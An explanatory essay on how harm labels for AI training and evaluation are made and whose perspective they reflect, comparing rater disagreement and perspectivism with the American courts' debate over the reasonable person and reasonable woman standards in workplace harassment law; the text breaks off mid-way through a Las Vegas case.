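# Whose perspective should define the harm labels used to train and evaluate AI models

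## What harm labels are and how they are made

A harm label is a recorded judgment that a text, or an AI model's response, is offensive, harassing, unsafe or otherwise harmful. Developers collect many of these labels, training models on some and using others to check how well models behave. A rater is the person who supplies the judgment, or a model that stands in for a person. Raters often disagree about harm, sometimes because one of them was careless and sometimes because they see the matter differently. Most datasets nevertheless keep a single label for each text, so somebody has to decide which judgment to keep.

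### From a comment to a label

Suppose a reader comments under a news story about immigration: "They should go back where they came from." A company that wants to filter harmful comments needs labelled examples. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on how computers process human language, divides the usual labelling procedure into six steps. The company selects the comment along with thousands of others. It defines what it is looking for, say toxicity, and writes a guideline with a fixed set of answers, perhaps "offensive" and "normal". Several raters then label each comment independently. The company measures how far they agreed and combines their answers into one label per comment, usually by majority vote.

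The raters may be experts. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) notes that this word can mean scholars of the subject, victims of hate speech, activists, and often the researchers' own students and friends. Otherwise the company hires raters through a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where it can filter them by country or skill but has less control over who they are. Some of these raters will answer far more questions than others.

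If five raters read a comment and four call it offensive, the dataset's record of the comment depends on its aggregation rule, which turns several answers into one label or score. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules used in three collections of toxic text. Two of them, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, use the majority answer, so they would label the comment "offensive" and the label would not show that one rater disagreed. The Jigsaw dataset of about 1.8 million texts would give it 0.8, the share of raters who called it offensive. A label that records such a share is called a soft label, and a dataset that keeps all five answers is said to have disaggregated labels.

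The company can now train a guardrail model, a classifier that flags or blocks unsafe text. OpenAI explained in October 2025 that in the traditional method, the classifier is not given the written policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the texts marked unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. If the labels lean towards one group's view of harm, the classifier has nothing else to learn from. Developers also ask raters which of two responses they prefer, train a reward model on the answers, and then use the reward model to train another model. They can also keep harm labels as a test set, where a model that gives the fifth rater's answer about the immigration comment is marked wrong.

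### Where a viewpoint enters

To interpret a label of "offensive", one needs to know what the rater was asked, because the wording of the question is already a choice of viewpoint. Arhin and colleagues drew 100 texts from each of their three datasets and relabelled them under three instructions. For a "strict" label, raters treated certain words as offensive wherever they appeared. For a "relaxed" label, they considered whether there was any instance in which the text could pass as normal. For the last label, they considered whether it would be normal coming from a member of the group it mentions. The texts stayed the same, but the majority labels shifted with the instruction, and under none of the three did they match the original labels perfectly. The paper's five authors did the rating themselves (only three of them for one dataset), and they offer the results as propositions for others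 to test.

Labels also depend on who the raters are. Arhin and colleagues report that 80% of the raters behind the Social Bias Inference Corpus identified as white. Among Black raters, 17.4% disagreed with a final label at least once, compared with 12% of white raters. This comparison is crude because raters who label more texts have more chances to disagree, and it doesn't show how often a different panel would have reversed a label. In HateXplain, one person helped label 5,730 of the 20,148 texts, about 28% of the dataset. Each text had three raters. If this person read remarks like the immigration comment as ordinary politics, such remarks in that 28% would already have one of their three votes for that reading.

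The aggregation rule can determine the label even with a well-chosen panel. Suppose one rater in five belongs to the target group, the group that a text is about or is likely to hurt. If those raters always object to a certain kind of remark and nobody else does, majority vote will label every such remark "normal". Adding more raters in the same proportions will not change this. A majority label also may not reflect any individual rater's outlook. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) cites a study of emotion recognition in which raters on average agreed with the majority less than half the time. In another study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none matched the majority in more than 89% of cases.

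With a soft label, somebody still has to pick a cut-off, because a filter must either delete a comment or leave it up. Arhin and colleagues counted a Jigsaw comment as offensive if its score was 0.5 or higher. With a cut-off of 0.2, a comment would count as offensive if one rater in five objected to it. The score also doesn't show the number of raters, which ranged from 3 to 4,936 per Jigsaw comment.

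### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which all raters gave the same answer. It flatters the raters when most texts are harmless. Imagine that two people each mark 10 comments in 100 as offensive but choose the same comment only five times. They agree on 90 of the 100, counting the 85 that both passed. Two people marking 10 each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

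κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, which matters on crowdsourcing platforms, where no rater labels every item.

For a long time, researchers took low agreement between raters as a sign of bad data. They assumed that every text has one correct label, so if two raters disagreed, at least one was wrong, because either the instructions were vague or someone lacked training. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, trace the habit to this belief in a single truth. Researchers also treated agreement as a rough ceiling on how well a computer could do the same task. To raise agreement, they usually gave raters more training, had them discuss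 their labels until they converged, or wrote longer guidelines.

Longer guidelines raise agreement among raters, but they can also lead raters to wrong answers, as an example from Aroyo and Welty shows. In one project, raters had to mark where people were, and the guidelines required them to treat geographic relations as static. They therefore had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital when the sentence said she "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Everyone who followed the rule would agree on an answer that contradicts a plain reading of the sentence, so agreement shows that raters applied the same rule but not that the rule was good.

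In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts a single answer for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but argues that this assumption often fails for questions like "Is this comment toxic?" Kappa can be low either because raters perceive a comment differently or because some raters are careless. Frenda and colleagues distinguish disagreement, which can be counted, from subjectivity, which is how far a rater's own perception shapes the answer, and reliability, which is whether the rater can be trusted. One method in their survey adds test items with objectively correct answers and judges raters on those alone. A rater who passes these checks and still calls the immigration comment harmless is probably not answering carelessly.

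Basile tried to separate subjectivity from difficulty in a simulation. Ten artificial raters, split evenly between two backgrounds, labelled 1,000 items. One setting controlled how often raters made mistakes, and another controlled how often the right answer depended on background. With majority labels, a classifier's accuracy fell as the task grew harder, but this link weakened as the task became more subjective. The link was much clearer when Basile trained and tested a separate classifier on each rater's answers and averaged the scores. The simulation shows that a single accuracy score against majority labels can mix up error and difference of opinion. It doesn't measure how subjective real harm labels are, because Basile built the two backgrounds into the data.

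### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters can reflect legitimate viewpoints, and that developers should preserve this disagreement in their data, models and tests. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak and strong forms. Under weak perspectivism, developers collect many judgments on each text but may still reduce them to one label before training. Under strong perspectivism, they keep the judgments separate in training or testing.

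The idea began outside harm labelling, in work by Aroyo and Welty largely on medical sentences, where raters had to say how a drug and a disease were related. Raters agreed completely when a sentence clearly called antibiotics a treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that mentioned a wartime shortage of antibiotics and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The disagreement was useful because it showed which sentence was unclear. Yet their method also marked down any rater who consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally agreed with no other individual. That is a sensible defence against spam when the sentences are medical, but on a panel judging harassment it could exclude the only member of the target group.

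In 2020 Basile extended the argument to offensive language and made it much stronger. He argued that when raters differ because their opinions differ, all of them are correct, and a dataset should give their answers equal consideration. He also asked researchers to publish every individual label and to test models against those labels. The following year he, Cabitza and other colleagues set out perspectivism as a general framework. Plank prefers the term "human label variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct. She accepts that some labels are simply errors, and she considers distinguishing them from real variation an unsolved problem.

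By 2024, Frenda and colleagues were able to survey 37 perspectivist publications, nearly all from 2020 or later. More than half of the datasets concerned hate speech or other undesirable language, but only a few reported the raters' social backgrounds. Without that information, readers can see that raters disagreed but not whether they disagreed along group lines. Frenda and colleagues found papers partly through an open appeal to sympathetic researchers and a workshop on the subject, so their survey describes the movement but gives little evidence of how common its methods are elsewhere. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and still calls majority vote the standard practice. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) found that perspectivists' testing methods vary too much for easy comparison. In many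 studies, researchers also assume that the raters who supplied the training data are the people the system will later serve, which is rarely true in practice.

Perspectivism is most persuasive as advice to keep each annotator's answer. A developer can always compute the majority from five stored answers but can never recover the five from the majority alone. Perspectivism is less helpful when a filter has to act on a comment. Both readings of the immigration comment may be sincere and defensible, but the filter must either delete it or leave it up.

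### Written policies and model raters

Large laboratories have moved part of this work from human raters to models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a guardrail model that labels content by reasoning from a written policy it is given. A developer can change the policy without collecting new examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), released in March, is a set of safety policies formatted as prompts for the model. Anthropic has done something similar in training. It publishes a constitution, a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Human raters supply the same kind of judgment in a preference dataset, a record of which responses people preferred.

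Developers still use labelled examples. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the 120b model matched a reference set of "golden" labels in 46.3% of cases on an internal test. A case counted as a match only if the model was right under every policy supplied at once. According to the same report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better. Tests of the laboratories' main models also depend on policy. For GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI measured whether outputs were disallowed under the relevant company policy.

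A clear advantage of written policies is that outsiders can read and dispute them when a company publishes them. But the policy's author now frames the question, and a model replaces the human rater. If the policy forbids "demeaning" remarks without saying demeaning to whom, the model will fill that gap based on its training. Human checkers may not catch this. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people making labels to people checking labels made by models, and report that checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. With millions of items, people can only make spot checks.

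The immigration comment still needs a label, whoever or whatever assigns it. Immigrants may find it threatening while most other readers see it as rough politics, and more careful rating will not remove that difference. When groups disagree about harm, someone has to decide whose judgment the label should record. American courts faced a similar problem in workplace harassment cases, where they had to decide from whose point of view to judge the conduct.

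## How courts chose a point of view for judging harassment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating against workers in their "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The statute does not mention harassment. Congress added the word "sex" at the last minute on the House floor and, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), left almost no record of what it meant the ban on sex discrimination to cover.

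Judges worked out the law of harassment case by case. A worker sues in a federal trial court, and the losing side can appeal to a circuit court, which usually covers one region of the country. Its rulings bind only the trial courts in that region, so circuits can disagree for years until the Supreme Court settles the question. In 1991, a woman in Michigan (Sixth Circuit) and a woman in California (Ninth Circuit) could file identical complaints and have them judged by different tests.

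### From lost pay to a hostile atmosphere

The idea that a workplace's atmosphere could itself be discriminatory came from a 1971 case about ethnicity, *Rogers v. EEOC*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sought patient records from an optometry business it believed was segregating Hispanic patients. The trial court thought this segregation might offend a Hispanic employee but would not give the employee grounds to sue. On appeal, as Burns (1994) recounts in *Evidence of a Sexually Hostile Workplace*, Judge Goldberg of the Fifth Circuit wrote that the statute protects workers psychologically as well as economically. He said discrimination could pollute a workplace badly enough to destroy the emotional stability of minority workers, but he did not mean that an employer breaks the law merely by uttering an ethnic slur that offends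 an employee. Later courts had to decide where each case fell between those two examples.

In 1980 the EEOC issued guidelines that applied the same idea to sex. They covered unwelcome sexual conduct with the "purpose or effect" of unreasonably interfering with a person's work or of creating an "intimidating, hostile, or offensive working environment". Because of the word "effect", a harasser did not have to intend any of this. The following year a circuit court accepted a claim of this kind for the first time, and in 1982 the Eleventh Circuit, in a case that a female police dispatcher had brought, broke the claim into five elements:

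- The complainant belongs to a protected group.
- The harassment was unwelcome.
- It happened because of the complainant's sex.
- It affected a term, condition or privilege of employment.
- The employer was responsible for it.

The dispute about viewpoint arose over the fourth element. When an employee keeps the same job and pay, someone has to judge whether the conduct was bad enough to change the employee's working conditions.

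The Supreme Court took up workplace sexual harassment in 1986. Mechelle Vinson had joined a bank as a teller-trainee in 1974. She testified that she gave in to demands for sex from her supervisor, Sidney Taylor, because she feared losing her job, that they had intercourse more than forty times, and that he fondled her in front of other employees and raped her on several occasions. Taylor denied her charges and attributed them to a business dispute, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Court Expands On-Job Ban on Sex Harassment*. The trial judge ruled against Vinson without deciding who was telling the truth. The judge found that any sexual relationship had been voluntary and had nothing to do with her keeping her job.

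In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a complainant did not need to show an economic loss. It also held that the judge should have asked whether Vinson's conduct showed that the advances were unwelcome, rather than whether she had taken part voluntarily, because a person can consent to something she does not want. The Court adopted Goldberg's limit about slurs and set the threshold that courts still use: harassment must be "sufficiently severe or pervasive" to alter the victim's working conditions and make them abusive. It did not specify who decides what counts as abusive, and Vinson's account of the facts did not require it to.

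### The reasonable person in *Rabidue*

The Sixth Circuit faced a less extreme case a few months later, in *Rabidue v. Osceola Refining Co.* Posters of naked and partly dressed women hung in the workplace, and one male employee habitually used obscene names for women, including the complainant, Vivienne Rabidue. The majority ruled against her, holding that the posters and remarks had only a trivial effect and did not seriously affect her psychological well-being.

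To reach this result, the judges made the test harder in several ways. According to Burns, they required a complainant to prove both that she was actually offended and that a "hypothetical reasonable individual" would have been, and they set a high threshold of serious psychological harm. They also thought a reasonable person would expect some sexual conduct at work, particularly where the wider society tolerated it or the workplace had a history of it. Courts that followed this approach tended to examine each incident separately and discard any that was not serious enough alone. A complainant could therefore lose even if she had suffered many small humiliations, although most circuits looked at all the circumstances together. Burns represented women in harassment suits and worked on a brief supporting the complainant in *Harris*, a later Supreme Court case, so she is not a neutral historian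 of these cases. But her point about separate incidents follows from the method itself, and at least one trial judge within the Sixth Circuit had already accepted that an abusive environment can consist of incidents too minor to sue over individually.

*The Reasonable Woman Standard*, a law review article, traces the standard to Judge Damon Keith's dissent in *Rabidue*. Keith objected that the majority's test would preserve ideas of reasonable behaviour "fashioned by the offenders". If men had long set the tone in a workplace, their usual conduct would define what a person could reasonably expect there. Keith proposed asking how a reasonable woman would see the conduct. Within a year another panel in the same circuit adopted that viewpoint, but the circuit still required serious psychological harm, a combination that would matter in *Harris*.

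### *Ellison v. Brady* and the reasonable woman

The Ninth Circuit adopted Keith's standard in 1991, in a case that involved no obscene names or touching. Kerry Ellison and Sterling Gray had desks about twenty feet apart at the Internal Revenue Service in San Mateo, California, but were not friends. In June 1986, when nobody else was in the office, Gray asked Ellison to lunch and she accepted. She alleged that he then began hanging around her desk and pestering her with unnecessary questions. In October she turned down his invitation to have a drink, and later a second invitation to lunch.

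On 22 October Gray handed Ellison a note saying that he had cried over her the night before and could not stand to feel her hatred for another day. The note scared her, and she walked away. Gray followed her into the hallway and insisted that they talk, but she left the building. She showed the note to their supervisor, Bonnie Miller, who called it sexual harassment. Ellison asked Miller to let her handle it herself, and got a male colleague to tell Gray to leave her alone. She then went to St. Louis for four weeks of training, where she received a card and a three-page, single-spaced letter from Gray. He wrote of "watching" and "experiencing" her from far away, referred several times to sex and promised another letter. Ellison later said she "didn't know what he would do next."

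Gray moved to the San Francisco office in November after Miller told him to stop contacting Ellison. He then filed union grievances and won the right to return after four more months if he promised not to bother her. Ellison filed a formal complaint. An investigator at her agency agreed with Miller that Gray's conduct was sexual harassment, but the Treasury Department rejected the complaint. A judge then dismissed her lawsuit without a trial because he considered the conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial". Several officials had read the same letters and come to opposite conclusions before the case reached the appeals court.

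The Ninth Circuit first considered how serious harassment must be to support a claim. It refused to follow *Rabidue*, reasoning that the Supreme Court had required the harasser's conduct to be severe or pervasive but had not required the victim to suffer severe damage. The court said employees should not have to put up with harassment until they need psychiatric help. It also said that a complainant needs to show fewer incidents when the acts are more serious. As an example, the judges cited another circuit's ruling that two incidents, in which someone hung a noose over an employee's work station, were enough to put before a jury.

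The majority then chose to look at the conduct from the victim's side. The judges reasoned that if a court asks only whether a reasonable person would do what the alleged harasser did, the answer may well be yes in a workplace where many people behave that way. Victims would then have no remedy because the harassment is common.

This argument supports judging the conduct from the perspective of the person who receives the attention rather than the person who gives it, but a court could do that by imagining a reasonable recipient of no particular sex. To justify using a reasonable *woman*, the judges argued that men and women tend to see sexual conduct differently. Women are far more often the victims of rape and sexual assault, so a woman who meets a mild form of harassment may understandably worry that it is a prelude to violence, while a man may look at the same conduct without that threat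 in mind. The majority concluded that a standard that ignores sex "tends to be male-biased" and to leave out women's experiences.

To support this step, the majority cited other courts' opinions, law review articles and crime statistics, including an estimate that 73 of every 100,000 females in the country were reported rape victims in 1988. The crime figures give women a reason to be warier than men, but they do not measure how differently women and men view a letter like Gray's. The dissenting judge complained that the majority had decided the point without evidence. The majority conceded that women hold a broad range of views and claimed only that many women share concerns that men do not necessarily share.

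Because women's views differ, the court required more than Ellison's own reaction. A woman who complains has to show that a reasonable woman would find the conduct severe or pervasive enough to make working conditions abusive. This requirement protects employers from having to accommodate what the judges called "the rare hyper-sensitive employee". The judges accepted that it leaves some women without a remedy for conduct that offends them. They added in a footnote that when a man complains, the right viewpoint is that of a reasonable man.

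Under this standard, good intentions are no defence. A supervisor who means a remark as a compliment can still create a hostile environment, because Title VII concerns the effects of a practice on workers rather than blame. The court observed that Gray, from his own point of view, could be seen as a modern Cyrano de Bergerac, the stage hero who courts a woman through eloquent letters. Nothing suggested that he wished Ellison harm, and in the long letter he had offered to leave her alone. A reader who judged the letters by Gray's intentions would probably agree with the trial judge that they were trivial. But Ellison had received them from a man she barely knew, after she had sent word that she wanted no contact.

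The majority also expected the legal standard to change as the views of reasonable women changed, so conduct that many people consider harmless today might count as discriminatory later. The judges hoped that men and women would each learn what offends reasonable members of the other sex, until the gap in perception closed. If that happened, the need for a separate viewpoint would shrink as people got used to applying it.

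The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable woman *could* see Gray's conduct as Ellison did, which was enough to revive her lawsuit, and left the disputed facts to the trial court. It applied the same viewpoint to the employer's response, requiring the trial court to consider whether a reasonable woman could find that Gray's mere presence in the office, six months later, made it hostile again.

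### Viewpoint and threshold in *Harris v. Forklift*

The circuits now disagreed about both the viewpoint and the threshold. The U.S. Supreme Court took another case, *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), but agreed to settle only whether a complainant must show psychological injury. The complainant, Teresa Harris, was a manager at an equipment rental company from 1985 to 1987. The company's president, Charles Hardy, told her in front of other employees, "You're a woman, what do you know". He suggested that they go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise, asked female employees to fetch coins from his front trouser pocket, and threw things on the ground for them to pick up. When Harris complained, he said he had been joking, apologised and promised to stop. A few weeks later he asked her in front of others whether she had promised a customer sex to win his business. She collected her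 pay on 1 October and quit.

The trial court called it "a close case" and ruled against Harris. It found that some of Hardy's comments "would offend the reasonable woman", and that a reasonable woman manager in Harris's circumstances would have been offended. But it did not think the comments were bad enough to seriously affect Harris's psychological well-being or to interfere with such a manager's work. The court had taken the viewpoint that Keith wanted, but Harris lost because it applied the threshold that he had dissented from.

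Side by side, the rulings show that a court can combine either viewpoint with either threshold.

| Ruling | Viewpoint | Threshold | Outcome for the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rabidue*, Sixth Circuit | Hypothetical reasonable individual | Serious effect on psychological well-being | Lost |
| *Harris*, trial court | Reasonable woman manager | Serious effect on psychological well-being | Lost |
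| *Ellison*, Ninth Circuit | Reasonable woman | Abusive conditions, without proof of psychological injury | Case revived |
| *Harris*, Supreme Court | Reasonable person | Abusive conditions, without proof of psychological injury | Case revived |

In all four decisions, the outcome matched how high the court set the threshold. The decisions involved different facts from three workplaces, so this pattern cannot prove that viewpoint made no difference, and a plaintiff whose case was revived could still lose. Harris's case is better evidence because the facts stayed the same. The trial court accepted that a reasonable woman would take offence but still dismissed the claim, so changing the viewpoint alone had not been enough to save it. A court could also lower the threshold without changing the viewpoint, which is roughly what the Supreme Court did next.

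The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement of psychological injury. Title VII applies, Justice O'Connor wrote, "before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown". An abusive workplace can hurt people's performance, drive them out or hold back their careers without making anyone ill. The Court described its standard as a middle path between punishing any offensive conduct and requiring a tangible psychological injury.

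The standard has two parts, and a complainant must satisfy both. Under the objective part, the conduct must be so severe or so pervasive that a reasonable person would regard the workplace as hostile or abusive. Under the subjective part, the complainant must have actually found it so. A claim from an unusually sensitive employee therefore fails if a reasonable person would not have found the environment hostile or abusive. A claim also fails if the employee was not bothered by the conduct, even if it would appal most people, because it did not change that employee's working conditions.

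Courts look at all the circumstances to decide whether an environment is abusive. O'Connor listed how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was physically threatening or humiliating rather than just an offensive remark, and whether it unreasonably interfered with the employee's work. Psychological harm is also relevant, chiefly as evidence that the complainant found the environment abusive. No single factor is essential, and O'Connor did not say how much weight each should get.

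Justice Scalia joined the opinion but doubted that it gave much guidance. He wrote that "abusive" is a vague word, and that adding "objectively" or appealing to a reasonable person makes it no clearer. He thought that in practice the opinion left the decision to "virtually unguided juries". Until Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to allow damages, judges generally decided federal sexual harassment claims alone, using their own idea of a reasonable person. The amendment meant that jurors could now make that judgment. Scalia had no better test. He considered asking only whether the conduct interfered with work, which would have given juries and employers firmer guidance, but found no basis for it in the statute. Justice Ginsburg wanted that question to dominate the inquiry. She explained that a complainant need not show that her output had fallen, only that a reasonable person in her situation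 would find the job harder to do.

O'Connor wrote "reasonable person" throughout and never explained why she had not written "reasonable woman". It helps explain the omission that neither party needed a ruling on viewpoint to win. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, Harris's lawyer said that the conduct would have offended "a reasonable person in her position", and Forklift no longer defended the psychological-injury requirement. The EEOC had also just proposed regulations under which the reasonable person test would include the perspective of people of the complainant's race, sex, religion and so on. O'Connor expressly declined to address them, and the agency withdrew the proposal the following year. Burns criticised the Court for failing even to acknowledge the debate about whose reasonableness counted.

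### The plaintiff's position

The Court came closer to an answer five years later. Joseph Oncale worked on an eight-man crew on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico. He alleged that three men on the crew, two with authority over him, subjected him to humiliating sexual acts and that one threatened to rape him. The lower courts held that a man could not sue under Title VII for harassment by male co-workers. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services, Inc.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Scalia, writing for the Court this time, refined the objective test by saying that courts should take all the circumstances into account and judge how severe the harassment was as "a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position" would.

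Scalia illustrated this with a professional football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field. This does not make the player's working environment abusive, but the coach's secretary could reasonably find the same act abusive back at the office. A description of the act alone would be identical in both cases and would omit the relationships and expectations that distinguish them.

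In Scalia's football example, the person's role and setting change between the field and the office, but their sex makes no difference, since he specified that the secretary could be "male or female". The example therefore does not support reading "the plaintiff's position" as the reasonable woman standard in neutral language. However, "all the circumstances" is broad enough to include the complainant's sex, and a lawyer could argue that a woman working among men who resent her is in a different position from a man on the same crew. *Oncale* permits that argument but does not require a court to accept it.

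Scalia also addressed the fear that Title VII would become a "general civility code" for American workplaces. He answered that the threshold excludes ordinary flirtation and horseplay, and that the harassment must also be discrimination because of sex. A reasonable person can find conduct abusive even if it doesn't treat one sex worse than the other, so a complainant can meet the requirements on viewpoint and threshold and still lose on this third one.

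That requirement is difficult to apply when everyone can hear the offensive talk. Ingrid Reeves was a sales representative at the Birmingham, Alabama, branch of a transport company, C.H. Robinson, and the only woman in her area. For about three years she heard sexually explicit radio programmes and male colleagues calling people "bitch" and "whore". When she complained about the radio, she was told to choose her own station, but when she did, others changed it back. The trial court found that she had no claim because the insults were not about her and the men in the room heard them too.

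The Eleventh Circuit's full bench reversed this in *Reeves v. C.H. Robinson Worldwide, Inc* (2010). The judges distinguished "general, indiscriminate vulgarity", which does not single out either sex, from derogatory remarks about women as women. The evidence contained many examples of both, and the remarks about women were enough for a jury to find that the company had treated Reeves worse because of her sex. As Courthouse News reported in *Sex-Specific Slurs Can Create Hostility at Work*, such insults can make a workplace hostile to women even when nobody directs them at a particular female employee. Reeves was the only person in the office who belonged to the group these remarks demeaned, though everybody heard them. Of these cases, hers is closest to that of someone reading abuse about their own group in a comment thread.

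In the reverse situation, a workplace is coarse towards everyone but treats one person worse. The Fifth Circuit, again with its full bench, decided such a case in 2013. An ironworker named Woods had joined a bridge-maintenance crew near New Orleans at a site the court called "an undeniably vulgar place", where the superintendent and the crew all used foul language. The superintendent made Woods a specific and frequent target. The court upheld the jury's finding of harassment, treating the crew's habits as part of the context but not as an excuse for what the superintendent did to Woods.

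### The law today

Under *Harris* and *Oncale*, which still govern, all federal courts ask whether the complainant found the environment abusive and whether a reasonable person would have. For the second question, they generally consider a reasonable person in the complainant's position. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that position includes the complainant's sex or race, and it has neither adopted nor rejected the reasonable woman standard.

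The circuits have filled the gap with different wording. The Ninth Circuit still considers the complainant's group. In *McGinest v. GTE Service Corp.* (2004), it extended *Ellison*'s approach to race, holding that courts should judge racial harassment from the perspective of a reasonable person of the complainant's racial or ethnic group. A federal trial court in Maine had done much the same in 1991. The Third Circuit's 1990 test referred to a reasonable person of the same sex in the complainant's position, but by 2013, in *Mandel v. M&Q Packaging Corp.*, the test referred to a reasonable person in like circumstances. Many other courts repeat the phrase from *Oncale*. Jurors must consider the complainant's sex or race if the wording mentions it; otherwise, the complainant's lawyer has to persuade them that it is a relevant circumstance.

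The EEOC addressed the question again in April 2024, in its *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*. It told employers and its own staff to apply the objective test from the perspective of a reasonable person in the complainant's position, as the Court had in *Oncale*. On 22 January 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind the entire guidance. Opponents had objected mainly to its treatment of gender identity, and the commissioners did not issue new advice on whose perspective to use. The guidance had never bound the courts. Title VII, the Supreme Court's decisions and the circuits' differing versions of the test remain in force.

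## Whether the reasonable woman standard is fair and changes verdicts

Courts that adopt the reasonable woman standard assume that women's outlooks are similar enough for one "reasonable woman" to represent them, and that telling judges and jurors to take her viewpoint will change some decisions. Anyone who asks raters to judge a text from the viewpoint of the group it targets makes the same assumptions. Lawyers have argued mostly about whether the standard is fair, while psychologists have measured how far women and men differ.

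### Judge Stephens's dissent

Albert Stephens, a trial judge sitting with the Ninth Circuit for *Ellison*, agreed with the majority that Kerry Ellison's claim should go to trial, but he dissented over the standard. He thought the term "reasonable woman" was ambiguous and that a case with such a thin record was the wrong place to introduce it.

Stephens saw nothing in Title VII to suggest that Congress wanted one test for women and another for men. Men can be targets of harassment too, so he proposed a word that covers everyone, such as "victim", "target" or "person". He also imagined a man and a woman complaining about the same conditions in the same workplace. Under the majority's rule, a court would have to judge those conditions from two viewpoints, and might find them lawful for one and unlawful for the other.

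The majority answered that the standard gives women no more protection than men and lets them work on an equal footing. That does not settle the two complaints, but split results are less strange than Stephens made them sound. In an example the Supreme Court later used, a smack on the buttocks that is harmless to a football player is abusive to a secretary. The *Ellison* majority went further, holding that sex alone can make such a difference, even between two people who do the same job.

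Stephens doubted this because he thought men could understand a woman's circumstances and how they affect her. Blackwood, in *The Reasonable Woman in Sexual Harassment Law and the Case for Subjectivity* (1992), replied that a man may understand a woman's reaction but may first have to look at the situation from her side. Other critics argue instead that if men and women see harassment so differently, a male juror cannot apply a woman's standard at all. The standard can therefore help only if men and women differ enough to affect verdicts but men can still imagine a woman's perspective.

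Stephens's best objection concerned evidence. No witness had been cross-examined, and the record did not show, for example, whether anything had happened during Ellison's visit to Sterling Gray's house that later made her afraid of him. He was surprised that the majority required no evidence about how men and women see such conduct, or about whether this particular man and woman were reasonable. He would have examined the workplace and considered an employee's particular sensitivities only after the employee had made them known.

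He also warned that a test focused on the victim could put her on trial, as defence lawyers had done to women in rape cases. Something like this happened in Vermont in 1991. Two women had accused a police chief of insulting his female employees, making graphic sexual comments to them and constantly trying to touch them. The judge told the jurors to consider the effect on a reasonable woman. They found for one of the women, who received $60,000 in damages, and against the other. Blackwood infers from the split verdict that the jurors thought the second woman had invited the behaviour. But under any version of the test, a complainant must show that the conduct was unwelcome, so a neutral standard would not have spared the second woman that scrutiny.

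### Whether a neutral standard is neutral

Some defenders of a woman's viewpoint did not want to expand harassment law. Rutherglen, in *Sexual Harassment* (1995), praised the existing law as moderate and argued that the "reasonable person" standard is not even neutral. People suffer sexual harassment because they are women or because they are men, so a juror who imagines how someone of no particular sex would react leaves out the reason for the harassment.

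Rutherglen did not expect jurors to manage this anyway. They would picture a reasonable person in the complainant's situation and have to decide whether her sex was part of that situation. Jurors who included it would in effect be applying the reasonable woman standard. The rest would use some mixture of male and female reactions, perhaps leaning towards those of their own sex. Verdicts would then depend more on who was on the jury.

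This argument requires men and women to react differently, and Rutherglen considered the differences "dramatic". His main evidence was an experiment that Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield ran on a college campus in 1978. An attractive stranger approached students of the opposite sex and asked one of three questions, chosen at random. When the stranger asked them to go out that night, half of the women and half of the men agreed. When the stranger suggested coming over to his or her apartment, 6% of the women and 69% of the men agreed. When the stranger proposed sex, none of the women and 75% of the men agreed.

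The gap is very large, but the experiment measured whether people would accept a stranger's offer, while a court has to decide whether repeated advances at work are abusive. A woman can refuse a date without finding the request abusive, and a man who would accept sex from a stranger might hate being pursued by a colleague. One man in four also refused the offer of sex, and a judge who relied on the majority of men would misjudge those men. A judge in a Las Vegas case did something very similar.

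### What most men would have welcomed

In the spring of 2002, Rudolpho Lamas took a job at the Las Vegas airport helping passengers who needed wheelchairs. His wife had died the previous September. That autumn a married colleague, Sylvia Munoz, began handing him notes asking him out, and he told her he was not interested. She then gave him a revealing photograph of herself and wrote that she had dreamed of them in the bath together. Later she made sexual gestures at him almost daily and got other employees to deliver messages for her. Some coworkers began to speculate that he was gay.

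Lamas complained to four managers. One called the harassment a joke and advised him to walk around singing "I'm too sexy for my shirt". His employer, Prospect Airport Services, had chosen him for an important assignment because it considered him its best performer. His work then suffered, and Prospect demoted him in March 2003 and fired him in June.

The EEOC sued the company, but the trial court dismissed the case. It held that the conduct was not severe and pervasive enough from the viewpoint of a reasonable man. The court noted Lamas's admission that most men in his circumstances would have "welcomed" the conduct. Lamas had attributed his embarrassment to his Christian background.

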